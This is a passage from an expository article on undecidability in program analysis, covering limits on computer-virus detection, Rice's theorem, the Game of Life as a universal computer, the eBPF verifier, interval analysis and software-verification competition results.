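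Cohen thought that watching a program's behaviour would not help either. A compiler infects another program only on particular inputs, and recognising those inputs would require recognising a virus by its text, as 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains. This rules out perfectly predicting what a run will do, but a tool that intervenes during the run does not need to predict it. It could block every attempt to modify a program file, though this would stop legitimate updates as well as infections. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a tool could not be perfect. The difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop it without also stopping useful behaviour.

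Cohen also claimed that some detector exists for any particular virus. This is true of a virus with a fixed text, such as his sample virus, which put 1234567 on the first line of every file it infected. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes a virus for which the claim is false. Each copy contains a subroutine and spreads only if the subroutine, applied to that copy, does not return "yes". Before spreading, it replaces the subroutine with a random program. For any detector C, one possible copy has C as its subroutine, and this copy spreads if and only if C fails to identify it as infected. Every detector therefore fails on this one virus, which is a stronger result than Cohen's proof that every detector fails on some virus.

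Chess and White thought the practical effect was small. A detector could flag every program with this structure, and no user would mind a false alarm about a program that differs from a working virus only in that it never spreads. The results still justify rejecting, without further study, any claim to detect all possible viruses without error.

A limit on a virus's length can make detection decidable but still very slow. Spinellis (2002) proved that reliably identifying a known mutating virus of bounded length is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. His virus carries a logical formula, and each generation tries the next combination of true and false for the formula's variables. To tell whether a given program could be a descendant, a detector would have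 to work out whether any combination makes the formula true. If users accept some false alarms, a detector can instead flag every program of this general form, in time proportional to the program's length.

Practical detectors make compromises of this kind, and Cohen had already suggested that users might accept both false alarms and missed viruses. Selçuk and colleagues describe a 2005 tool that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour, such as sending mass email, and returns "yes" or "don't know". Template matching is undecidable in general. In tests, the tool caught all 14 variants of two families of email worms, Netsky and Bagle. It missed all seven variants of a third, Sober, because the prototype could not match calls to a Visual Basic library, a limitation unrelated to undecidability. The tool could analyse about 98% of the harmless programs in the sample and raised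 no false alarms on them.

### Common mistakes with Rice's theorem

Anyone who claims that a question is undecidable should be able to describe the translated program T and show that it belongs to the family of programs the question is about. Most misuses of Rice's theorem either fail this test or infer too much from a correct result.

- Some people apply the theorem to a single program. A forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, argued from it that one software agent could not reliably establish properties of another from its source code. Replies pointed out that the theorem does not prevent proofs about specific programs. The error shows when the same argument would forbid a proof that a program consisting only of "return 0" halts.
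- Others leave out the word "extensional". Sakharov, in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, first gives an exact statement of the theorem and then summarises it as saying that only trivial properties of programs are decidable. Taken literally, the summary would make it undecidable whether a program contains a loop.
- A claim about reaching a line of code or using too much memory may be correct although Rice's theorem does not prove it. To detect this mistake, look for two programs that compute the same thing but differ in the property. If there are any, the claim needs its own reduction.
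- An argument may ignore restrictions on the programs. If they all have the same small fixed memory, or must stop within a set time, they cannot simulate an arbitrary p, so T is not one of them.
- People sometimes conclude that no tool can be useful for an undecidable property. Their argument usually doesn't mention false alarms, missed violations or the answer "don't know", and a checker that allows any of these is outside the theorem.

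## A worked case: will a pattern ever appear in Conway's Game of Life?

The Game of Life is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to one fixed rule. The British mathematician John Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner popularized it in *Scientific American* in 1970. It is Turing-complete, even though it doesn't look like a programming language, so no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether a chosen target pattern will ever appear. Small changes to the question can make it decidable.

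### The rules and the glider

The grid is infinite, and each cell is either live or dead. A cell has eight neighbours, including the four that touch it only at a corner. At each step, or *generation*:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and any other live cell dies;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

A *block* is a two-by-two square of live cells. It never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two.

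A *glider* has five live cells (`#`) and moves:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells, one at the left of the middle row and one just below the bottom row, come to life because each has three live neighbours. Each of the next three steps also removes two cells and adds two. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right, and the cycle repeats for as long as nothing gets in the way.

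### A computer made of gliders

In November 1970 Bill Gosper found a *glider gun*, a pattern that returns to its original shape every 30 generations and sends out a new glider each time. The mathematician Kun explains that the stream of gliders can carry bits, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Rendell's doctoral thesis, *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (2014), describes how Conway made logic gates from streams that cross at right angles, timed so that colliding gliders destroy each other.

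- **NOT:** Send a full stream from a gun across the input. A glider in the input destroys the gun's glider, and a gap lets it through, so what remains of the gun's stream carries the opposite bits.
- **AND:** Send the gun's stream across input A and then across input B. The gun's gliders reach B only where A has a gap, and there they destroy any glider in B. B's gliders therefore survive only where A had one too.
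- **OR:** Use the same crossing, but keep what remains of the gun's stream. It has a glider only where A and B both had gaps, so a NOT gate turns it into "A or B".

Two full streams from such guns collide when they cross, so the designer removes every other glider to let the streams pass through each other.

Gliders that circulate in a loop can store bits. One of Rendell's memory cells has a loop with room for eight gliders, each of which takes 240 generations to go round. But a fixed number of loops is a finite memory, and halting is decidable for machines with a fixed finite memory. Conway therefore stored a number as the distance of a block from a home position. One carefully timed group of gliders pushes the block further out along a diagonal, another pulls it back, and a further signal detects when the block is at home, which means the number is zero. The grid has no edge, so the number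 has no upper limit. Conway's design needed 30 gliders to add one to the number. Dean Hickerson's 1990 version needs three gliders to add one and two to subtract one.

A few such counters can replace a Turing machine's tape. If the tape contains only 0s and 1s, the parts to the left and right of the head can each be read as a binary number whose last digit is next to the head. Moving the head one square doubles one number and halves the other, and the remainder from the halving is the symbol now under the head. A machine can do this with three kinds of instruction: add one to a counter; subtract one from a counter, or jump to another instruction if it is at zero; and halt.

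Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy published this argument in their 1982 book *Winning Ways*, but it was a design on paper. In 2000 Rendell built a working Turing machine in Life. It had three states and three symbols, and it doubled a row of marks on its tape. The tape had a short fixed length, so this machine did not prove universality. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes a later version that keeps building new tape at both ends. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, this 2011 version was the first of his machines to achieve full universality from a finite starting pattern.

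Paul Chapman had already built a universal counter machine in 2002. It has twelve counters and 87 instructions, and starts with about 240,000 live cells. Five of the counters describe the counter machine it imitates. Each of the five stores a list as one number by using the entries as exponents of successive primes, so the list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. Adding 1 and 1 this way took about 32.5 million generations.

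### The reduction

A *target* is a finite patch of cells, each specified as live or dead. It appears if some generation contains it anywhere on the grid. Suppose a checker D could determine, for every finite starting pattern and every target, whether the target ever appears. A reduction could then use D to decide the halting problem.

A translator takes a program p and an input x, encodes both as numbers, and writes out Chapman's machine with its blocks at the matching distances. In this machine, a small moving pattern called a spaceship starts each instruction by travelling along that instruction's row. The translator adds a device to the halt instruction's row. When the spaceship travels along that row, the device releases gliders that collide and build the target in an empty part of the grid. Such construction is possible. Adam Goucher's universal computer-constructor, which Rendell also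 describes, has an arm that builds stationary objects from gliders.

- If p halts on x, the machine reaches its halt instruction and the target appears.
- If p runs for ever on x, no spaceship enters that row and the device never fires. The target then never appears, as long as nothing else produces it.

D would therefore decide whether p halts on x, so D cannot exist. The starting patterns in this argument differ only in the distances of a few blocks, so the question is undecidable even for this narrow family.

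The second case needs a guarantee that the target does not appear by accident. A block or a glider would not work as a target, because the running machine contains many of them. Before the halt, the target must not match any patch of the grid in any generation, including the short-lived shapes that form during collisions and anything far out along the counters' diagonals. A tightly packed square array of a million blocks is a safe choice. It contains four million live cells, far more than Chapman's machine ever has in so small a square. That machine's 240,000 live cells are spread over a rectangle of 3,800 by 18,860. A designer who wants a smaller target can list every patch of the chosen size that the machine can produce and pick one that is not on the list. The task is finite because the parts repeat their movements and the gliders keep to fixed tracks.

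The machine must also simulate the program correctly forever. Chapman later built a second version from parts that stay still until a glider hits them, and Rendell describes a timing fault in it. The signal that triggers an instruction moves more slowly than the gliders that prepare the next one. If a glider overtakes the signal, the machine starts running two instructions at once, then many more. A do-nothing instruction in the right place prevents this. Without it, the machine might reach its halt instruction even though p never halts, and the reduction would fail.

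The question is easy for some target patterns. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, found a patch of 22 by 28 cells, with a few missing at each corner, that can be present in one generation only if it was in the same place in the previous one. It therefore appears at some point if and only if the starting pattern contains it, which a program can check.

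The question is semi-decidable for targets in general. A finite pattern spreads by at most one cell in each direction per step, so a program can compute each generation in full, search it for the target, and find the target if it ever appears. But no procedure can confirm every case in which the target never appears, just as none can confirm every case in which a program never deletes a given file.

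### Changing the question

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Does the target appear within t steps? | decidable |
| Does it ever appear on a finite board that wraps around? | decidable, but slow in the worst case |
| Does it ever appear on the infinite grid? | undecidable; a procedure can confirm every "yes" |
| Does a finite pattern ever die out? | undecidable; a procedure can confirm every "yes" |
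| Does a finite pattern have a predecessor? | decidable, but NP-complete |
| Does a pattern that repeats across the whole grid have a predecessor? | undecidable; a procedure can confirm every "no" |
| Is a given two-dimensional rule reversible? | undecidable; a procedure can confirm every "yes" |

A limit of t steps makes the question decidable, as it does for halting. The question is also decidable on a finite board that wraps around, where a glider that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Such a board has finitely many states, so every run must eventually repeat one. A board of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Going through them all at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years, although a run may repeat a state much sooner.

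This calculation needs little memory, because the program only has to store the current board and a count of the steps. It can stop when the count reaches 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 101 binary digits. Salo and Törmä note that the question of whether one state of a wrap-around board ever leads to another is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a program can answer it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the board, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved within such a memory limit. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. For two finite patterns on the infinite grid, the same question is undecidable.

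A pattern dies out if it leaves no live cells. *Winning Ways* proposed a computer that destroys itself with its own gliders after finishing its calculation. If it destroys itself only then, it dies out exactly when its program halts, so whether a pattern dies out is undecidable. An accident is easier to rule out here, because a computer that is still running always has live cells and an empty grid stays empty. Wolfram Science gives examples from a cellular automaton with four colours. One pattern dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017, while the fate of two others is still unclear after a million.

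So far the rest of the grid has started out empty. Salo and Törmä also asked whether one patch can turn into another if the surroundings may be anything. They enclosed a computation in a thick ring made of copies of their self-preserving patch. If the ring is there at the end, it must have been there throughout. Anything crossing it from outside would have destroyed it, so the computation inside ran undisturbed, whatever the rest of the grid contained. They used this to prove that the question is at least as hard as any PSPACE problem.

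### Looking backwards

A *predecessor* of a pattern is a grid that turns into it in one step. Some patterns, called Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor and can only occur at the start. Esolang's *Game of Life* dates the first explicit example, a 33-by-9-cell pattern, to 1971.

A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so a program can check whether an n by n patch has a predecessor by trying every way to fill the n + 2 by n + 2 square centred on it. This is harder for a finite pattern on an otherwise dead grid, because its predecessor might have live cells arbitrarily far away. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2022) proves that in Life it is enough to check a rectangle containing the pattern, plus a surrounding border of dead cells four cells thick. If this larger patch has a predecessor, so does the whole grid. Whether such a pattern has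 a predecessor is therefore decidable for Life, although it is undecidable for some other two-dimensional cellular automata.

Salo and Törmä (2023) showed in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that deciding whether a finite pattern has a predecessor is also NP-complete. They did this by building logic circuits out of predecessors. The wires are lines of live cells, two cells thick. If the predecessor of a wire contains a row of four live cells across it, the rule forces two empty rows to follow, then another row of four, and so on along the wire. These rows can be in any of three positions, two of which stand for 0 and 1. Other patches act as gates by allowing only certain combinations of positions. The finished pattern has a predecessor if and only if some choice of inputs satisfies the circuit. Unlike in the glider computer, nothing moves in this construction,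 and the computation consists of finding a single earlier generation.

Salo and Törmä then used these circuits to encode a tiling problem in Life. The problem is to decide whether copies of a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the whole plane so that touching edges match. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that this is undecidable. The circuits translate any set of tiles into a rectangle of Life cells, and the grid that repeats this rectangle in every direction has a predecessor if and only if the tiles can cover the plane. So it is undecidable whether such a repeating grid has a predecessor. When a grid has no predecessor, a procedure can still confirm this, because the grid always contains a finite patch that has none.

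The forward problem for the same grid is decidable, because every generation repeats with the same rectangle and the grid therefore behaves like a finite board that wraps around. A predecessor, however, need not repeat. Salo and Törmä used a set of eleven tiles that can cover the plane only without repetition to construct a rectangle of 6,210 by 37,800 cells. The grid made by repeating this rectangle has predecessors, but none of them repeat.

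Some patches can appear after any number of steps, given a suitable starting grid for each number. Salo and Törmä proved that recognising these patches is at least PSPACE-hard, but it is still not known whether the problem is undecidable. Particular facts about these patches can still be proved. *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (Gan, Li and Zhu, 2026) constructs two patches, one a quarter turn of the other. Each can occur in a grid that has ancestors going back any number of steps, but no such grid contains both, however far apart they are. If a grid contains either patch, its ancestors must contain the same patch and a strip that gets longer the further back one goes. One patch's strip is vertical and the other's is horizontal, so in a distant enough ancestor the strips would cross and require the same cell to be both live and dead.

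### Asking about rules instead of patterns

A cellular automaton is *reversible* if every grid has exactly one predecessor. Life is not reversible, because an empty grid and a grid with a single live cell both lead to an empty grid. But Jarkko Kari proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-dimensional cellular automaton is reversible. *A Survey of Cellular Automata* (2016) dates this result to 1990, and Amoroso and Patt's algorithm for the one-dimensional case to 1972. *Statistical Mechanics of Surjective Cellular Automata* (2013) states that, in two dimensions, it is also undecidable whether every grid has at least one predecessor.

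Kari's theorem concerns varying rules, whereas the reduction above fixed Life's rule and varied the starting pattern. The theorem does not rule out an easy answer for a single rule such as Life's. Reversibility is also semi-decidable. The inverse of a reversible rule is itself a cellular automaton, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains, so a program can go through all possible rules and check whether each one undoes the given rule. Kari's theorem implies that no program can compute in advance how far this search must go before it is safe to give up.

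### Five cells that take 1,103 steps to settle

The R-pentomino is a starting pattern of five cells:

```
.##
##.
.#.
```

The R-pentomino, a pattern of five cells, grows into a large, irregular and constantly changing mass, and settles only after 1,103 steps. It leaves stationary objects, others that flip between two shapes, and six gliders moving away. Guy discovered the glider in 1969 while Conway's group was trying to follow the pattern's development. There is no evident way to find out how many steps the five cells will take to settle except by computing the generations.

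Nevertheless, the R-pentomino is a single pattern, and its fate is known. Once it has settled, the remaining objects repeat and the gliders never hit anything, so a program can work out every patch that will ever appear. There is even a formula for a lone glider's position, which after four million steps is a million cells further along its diagonal.

Undecidability doesn't require irregular behaviour like this. Each gun, gate and counter in Chapman's machine works exactly as designed, and anyone who knows the design can predict the result of adding 1 and 1 without computing 32.5 million generations. But no procedure can determine, for every set of starting distances of the blocks, whether the machine will halt.

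## Getting an automatic answer by limiting the system or accepting a partial one

For an undecidable property, no checker can at once be sound (it misses no violations), complete (it raises no false alarms), guaranteed to finish, and applicable to every program. Designers have to give up at least one of these, and what users gain depends on that choice.

| What the tool gives up | What its users gain | Examples |
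|---|---|---|
| working on every program | a right answer every time, for the programs it accepts | model checkers for finite-state designs |
| completeness | reliable certificates, usually within a reasonable time | Astrée, Goblint, Mopsa, the Linux eBPF verifier |
| soundness | bug reports on very large programs, or reports that are nearly all genuine | PREfix, bounded model checkers |
| always finishing | a reliable answer whenever one comes | CPAchecker, UAutomizer |

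PREfix, an error finder from Microsoft, gives up soundness, so an empty report does not prove that a program is free of errors. According to *Righting Software* (2004), it could trace errors across functions in programs of ten million lines, handle the full complexity of C++ and filter its own warnings. For a team with that much code, a list of likely bugs was probably more useful than a proof it could not get.

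CPAchecker and UAutomizer may run forever. Tools of this kind can start with a rough description of the program that allows everything the program can do and more. If the description allows a path to a violation, the tool checks whether the program can follow that path. If it can, the tool has found a bug. Otherwise, it refines the description to exclude the path and tries again. For some programs there is always another spurious path to exclude, so in practice users set a time limit.

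### Finite memory

A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so a tool called a *model checker* can in principle visit every state the program can reach and look for a bad one. The checker's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, as *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains, and each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. One kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A checker that had visited a billion states per second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶.

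Most programs reach only a tiny part of their possible states, and modern model checkers can handle many states at once. Model checking therefore works well for circuits, communication protocols and small embedded programs, where industry has mostly used it.

Every known method that works from the program's text, which is far shorter than a list of its states, takes time exponential in the text's length in the worst case. Measured by that length, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the question about wrap-around Life boards, so it can be solved with little memory. A step counter works here as it does for those boards. For a program with one kilobyte of memory, the counter needs only one more kilobyte, but nobody can wait for it to reach 2⁸¹⁹².

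*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives an example that has no loops and only six true-or-false variables. The program computes whether for every a there is a b, such that for every c there is a d, such that for every e there is an f, that makes this formula true:

((a and b) or c) and (not d) and (e or f)

This is like asking who wins a game of six moves. One player sets a, c and e and tries to make the formula false, while the other sets b, d and f and tries to make it true. Here the first player wins by making a and c false, since the first bracket is then false whatever b is. Each extra variable adds about one line to the program and doubles the number of possible games. A computer can go through the games one at a time, reusing the same memory, but no known method always avoids exponentially many steps.

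Dividing the program into modules does not remove this difficulty either. The same article cites a 2005 result suggesting that, for systems built from finite-state components, no method can confine the explosive part of the computation to the number of components and keep the rest modest. These are worst-case results, however, and particular programs can be much easier.

### Checking up to a bound

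*Bounded model checking* covers only the first k passes through each loop. Aguirre and Garbervetsky, in *Automated Software Analysis Using SAT Solving*, list automated bounded verification alongside deductive verification as one of two approaches to software correctness. Suppose a program stores incoming items in ten slots, numbered 1 to 10:

```
i = 0
while another item arrives:
    i = i + 1
    store the item in slot i
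```

The tool copies the loop body k times and gives each copy its own variable. For k = 3, it gets the equations i₁ = 1, i₂ = i₁ + 1 and i₃ = i₂ + 1, and adds the condition that at least one of the three variables is greater than 10. It translates these into a logical formula and passes it to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true. No such values exist here, so the program has no violation in its first three passes. With k = 11, the solver finds values that describe a run where an eleventh item arrives and the program writes past the last slot.

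A clean result for k = 10 would cover every possible item but miss this fault. The tool can also use the solver to check whether the loop can run for more than k passes. If it cannot, the clean result is a full proof. Another extension, *k-induction*, tries to prove that any k safe passes in a row lead to another safe pass. If this holds and the first k passes are safe, all passes are safe.

### Languages in which every program halts

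Some programming languages allow only programs that halt, typically by requiring every loop and recursive call to decrease a counter. Nobody then has to check whether a program terminates, and such a language can still express many useful programs.

A language in which every program halts still cannot express every halting program. For example, it cannot express its own interpreter, a program I(p, x) that returns whatever p returns on input x. If it could, it could also express a program D(p) that returns I(p, p) + 1. Given its own text as input, D would have to return one more than it returns. In an ordinary language D would run forever on this input, but here every program halts, so the language cannot express I.

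Even when a program is guaranteed to halt, its other properties can still be hard to verify. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a short program that always halts because every loop counts down. The program takes any even number above 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, and crashes if there are none. Proving that it never crashes would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

The article adds that a programmer could make any program halt by giving each loop a counter that starts at 2¹⁰⁰. No user would notice the difference, because the counter would take trillions of years to run out. A guarantee that a program halts therefore has little practical use without a reasonable limit on its running time.

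### The Linux eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel restricts programs and accepts false alarms as well. The kernel is the core of the operating system, where a faulty program can crash the whole machine or expose its memory. eBPF, described in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), lets users load their own programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel runs each of these programs only if a checker called the *verifier* accepts it. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and terminates on all inputs.

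The verifier follows every path through the program, one instruction at a time. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it tracks the range of possible values in each *register*, a small store inside the processor, and in each slot of the program's working memory. It gives up after one million instructions, a limit given in the documentation's *BPF Design QA*. Twenty independent branches in a row create 2²⁰ paths, more than a million, and the verifier must check each one unless an earlier path covers it. Since Linux 5.3 it has also accepted loops with a bounded number of passes. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) notes that most programs never reach the limit, but the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

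The verifier avoids the halting problem because it never has to prove that a program runs forever. It rejects any program it cannot follow to the end within its limits, including some that would halt.

The ranges have become more precise over time. *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that copies data into an eight-byte buffer. In 2014 the verifier tracked only constants, so it accepted a copy of exactly eight bytes but rejected one whose length came from stored data, even if the program had just checked that the length was between 1 and 8. In 2016 the developers made the verifier track a minimum and maximum for each value, which later allowed it to accept such programs.

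This first version was unsound. A processor can read the same 64 bits as a signed number, such as −8, or as an unsigned number, here just below 2⁶⁴. The verifier stored a signed minimum and an unsigned maximum. In Yu's example, a program first makes an unsigned comparison that every value passes, and the verifier infers from it that the value is at least 0. A signed comparison then lets through only values up to 1. The verifier concludes that the value is 0 or 1 and allows the program to use it as a position in memory. But −8 passes both comparisons, so the program can write outside its permitted memory. In 2017 the developers fixed this by storing separate signed and unsigned ranges, and the verifier now rejects the program.

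The verifier also raises false alarms. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) presents five safe programs, each with an unsafe operation on a branch that no run can take. The standard verifier tracks both the known bits of a value and its range. On the impossible branch these contradict each other, but the verifier doesn't detect the contradiction, so it explores the branch and rejects the program. A modified verifier that does detect it accepts all five programs and gave the same verdict as the standard one on 5,563 existing test configurations.

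A rejected program can be hard to repair. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program that adds one to a number and keeps the last bit. When the program is compiled without optimisation, the verifier rejects it with an invalid memory access error. The message identifies the instruction where verification stopped, but the verifier may have lost the information it needed much earlier.

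*Keel* describes another remedy, in which the developer supplies a proof of whatever the verifier could not establish, and the kernel only has to check that proof. Two projects have used this method to get the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it had rejected.

The verifier's approval is only as reliable as the verifier and the steps that follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 bugs in the verifier in 2026; maintainers had already patched the one the researchers described. After the verifier accepts a program, a compiler translates it into machine instructions. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that a fault in this compiler can make the program behave differently from the version the verifier approved.

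### Interval analysis

Following every path is practical for small programs, but most software has far too many paths. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, replaces exact values with a simpler description and merges paths where they meet. One simple description is an interval. Take this program:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 2
y = 1 / (x - 101)
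```

In a real run, x takes the values 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100. The loop then stops, and the last line divides 1 by −1.

An interval analysis computes a range for x at the top of the loop. At the start the range is [0, 0]. One pass turns 0 into 2, so the range that covers both is [0, 2]. Later passes give [0, 4], [0, 6], and so on, for about fifty passes in total. With a limit of a million instead of 100, the analysis would take about half a million passes, and if the loop had no limit, it would never end.

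*Widening* avoids this by guessing. When one end of the range keeps growing, the analysis moves it to infinity and then checks the guess:

1. The range has grown from [0, 0] to [0, 2], so the analysis widens it to [0, ∞).
2. The loop body runs only when x is below 100, so the values that enter it lie in [0, 99].
3. Adding 2 gives [2, 101]. Together with the starting value 0, this gives [0, 101].
4. This lies inside [0, ∞), so no pass leads outside the guessed range, and the guess is correct.
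5. The analysis can now replace [0, ∞) with the narrower range [0, 101], which is also correct by the same calculation.

The result is an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time a run reaches a given point in the program. The range contains the starting value, and no pass through the loop takes the value outside it. The deciders for the five-state busy beaver problem used the same kind of argument to show that some machines never halt.

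When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so the analysis puts it in [100, 101]. The divisor x − 101 is then in [−1, 0], which includes 0, so the analysis warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because x is always even and can never be 101. The analysis can't rule out 101 because the interval includes both even and odd numbers.

The designer can eliminate this alarm by also tracking whether x is even or odd. The only even number in [100, 101] is 100, so the divisor must be −1. Other false alarms arise because an interval describes one variable at a time. If a program always keeps i equal to j and both lie in [0, 100], a plain interval analysis puts i − j in [−100, 100], although it is always 0. Some analysers also track relations between variables, which takes more time and memory. *Keel* attributes many of the eBPF verifier's rejections of safe programs to the verifier's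 failure to track such relations. No fixed set of descriptions eliminates false alarms for every program, because the analysis would then be a decision procedure for an undecidable problem.

It may still be enough for one kind of program. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser that the Cousots and their colleagues developed in Paris, checked the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C. It proved that the software had no run-time errors of the kinds it checked, such as division by zero and access outside an array, and it raised no false alarms. The developers had designed Astrée for control software of this type, which does not use recursion or request memory while running, and had added special descriptions for the digital filters it contains. Nothing guaranteed that Astrée would do as well on other kinds of program.

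### Proving that a loop stops

An invariant can show that a program never does something bad, but it doesn't by itself show that the program ever finishes. A tool can prove that a loop stops by finding a *ranking function*. This is a whole-number quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall below some fixed limit, like n in the subtraction loop. In the next example, both variables are whole numbers of any size, and both keep growing:

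```
while x < y:
    x = x + 2
    y = y + 1
```

Neither x nor y can serve as the ranking function alone, but a tool can solve for p and q that make the combination p·x + q·y work. Each pass changes the combination by 2p + q, which must be −1 or less. The combination must also have a lower limit as long as x < y. Choosing p = −1 and q = 1 meets both conditions and gives y − x, which falls by exactly 1 on each pass and is at least 1 whenever the loop continues. If x starts at 0 and y at 5, the loop stops after five passes.

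Standard methods for solving inequalities can find such coefficients quickly. If no single combination works, a tool can try a list of quantities, such as a pair in which either the first falls, or the first stays the same and the second falls. To prove that a loop never stops, a tool can look for a set of states that the loop can reach and never leave.

If a loop with no outside input always stops, it has a ranking function, which is the number of passes left. The hard part is finding a formula for this number, or for another suitable quantity, and proving that it falls with each pass. For the Collatz loop, such a formula and proof would settle the conjecture. Because the halting problem is undecidable, any tool that never gives a wrong answer will fail to find a proof for some loops that stop, but many ordinary loops need only a simple formula.

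*Verifying loops* (2010), a blog post from a vendor of verification tools, recommends proving that every loop terminates, except the outermost loop in embedded control software, which may be meant to run forever.

### How often the tools succeed

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests automatic tools on a public collection of programs. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks for C. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The six properties include memory safety, the absence of numerical overflow, and termination. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

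The scoring penalises wrong answers heavily. A correct proof earns two points and a correctly reported violation one point, while a false alarm costs 16 points and a wrong proof 32. For many tasks, the tool must also supply a *witness*, which is evidence for its answer, and a separate program has to confirm it before the task counts as solved. These were the three highest-scoring tools overall and for termination:

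| Tasks | Tool | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C tasks (36,402) | UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 7 | 3 |
| | CPAchecker | 21,632 (59%) | 4 | 0 |
| | Symbiotic | 16,158 (44%) | 2 | 3 |
| Termination (2,146) | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| | UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 0 | 0 |
| | AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 0 | 0 |

CPAchecker solved more tasks than UAutomizer but came second, because the overall score adjusts for the large differences in category size and gives more points for proofs. The leading tools rarely gave wrong answers. UAutomizer gave ten, along with more than 17,000 correct ones, 736 of which lacked a required confirmation. Most of the other tasks remained unsolved. The organisers already have an expected answer for each task, so the unsolved ones aren't necessarily unsolvable.

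The results also show how much processor time a tool can save by giving up completeness. One ranking counts only proofs that a property holds, not reported violations. In this ranking, Goblint, which uses abstract interpretation, solved 10,364 tasks in 24 hours of processor time, with no wrong proofs. UAutomizer solved 11,686 tasks, with three wrong proofs, but needed about 200 hours. Goblint earned no points from reporting violations.

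A tool that many developers find useful may do very badly under these rules. No team currently maintains the entry for Infer, a bug finder from Meta. SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) gives its score as −104,028 on 6,789 tasks in which a certain function can never run. Since the property holds in all of these tasks, every wrong answer is a false alarm. The penalty is 16 points each, so Infer must have raised at least 6,500 false alarms. Infer was not primarily designed to settle this question, so the score is a poor measure of the quality of its usual bug reports.

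The termination category contains 1,346 programs that halt on every input and 800 that do not. PROTON solved 83% of them, so a tool can settle many instances of the best-known undecidable problem within minutes. The best tool for reachability, the question of whether a certain function can ever run, solved 56% of the 14,375 tasks in that category. This doesn't show that termination is easier to check, because the two collections differ in difficulty.

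These percentages don't estimate how well the tools would do on new software. The tasks are public, and during a training phase the organisers repeatedly run the tools on them and send the results to the teams, who can then fix errors and submit new versions. Success also depends on the kind of program. On another 215 termination tasks, taken from Linux device drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 of a possible 257 points and PROTON only 37. The ranking in the main termination category would therefore mislead anyone choosing a termination tool for device drivers.

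## Proving one program correct, and what the proof leaves out

The tool that solved the most C tasks in the 2026 software verification competition left 41% of them unsolved. A person or an AI model can still look for a proof about one of those programs, and a machine can check it, because checking a proof is decidable even when the proof concerns an undecidable property. The proof's guarantee depends on the exact statement proved and on its assumptions.

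### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, and the last is the statement to be proved. A *proof checker* tests each statement in turn and always stops, because the list is finite. So the question "is this text a proof that program p meets specification s?" is decidable for every p and s, even when p is a program like Antihydra, which nobody has shown to halt or to run forever.

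Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A program could run the checker on all possible texts in order of length, but it would search forever if there is no proof. For an undecidable property, no sound procedure finds a proof or a refutation for every program.

Nobody can calculate in advance how long such a search will take, either. Suppose a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of every provable statement. A program could then try all texts up to that length and, if it found no proof, correctly report that none exists. The program would decide which statements are provable, but this is undecidable for any consistent axioms that can describe the runs of programs. Some short statements therefore have only extremely long proofs.

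The checker rejects a proof if any step is wrong, whether an unreliable AI model or a careful logician wrote it. Developers can therefore use proofs that an AI model wrote and nobody has read.

### Proving a loop correct

This program divides a by b, using only subtraction and addition:

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

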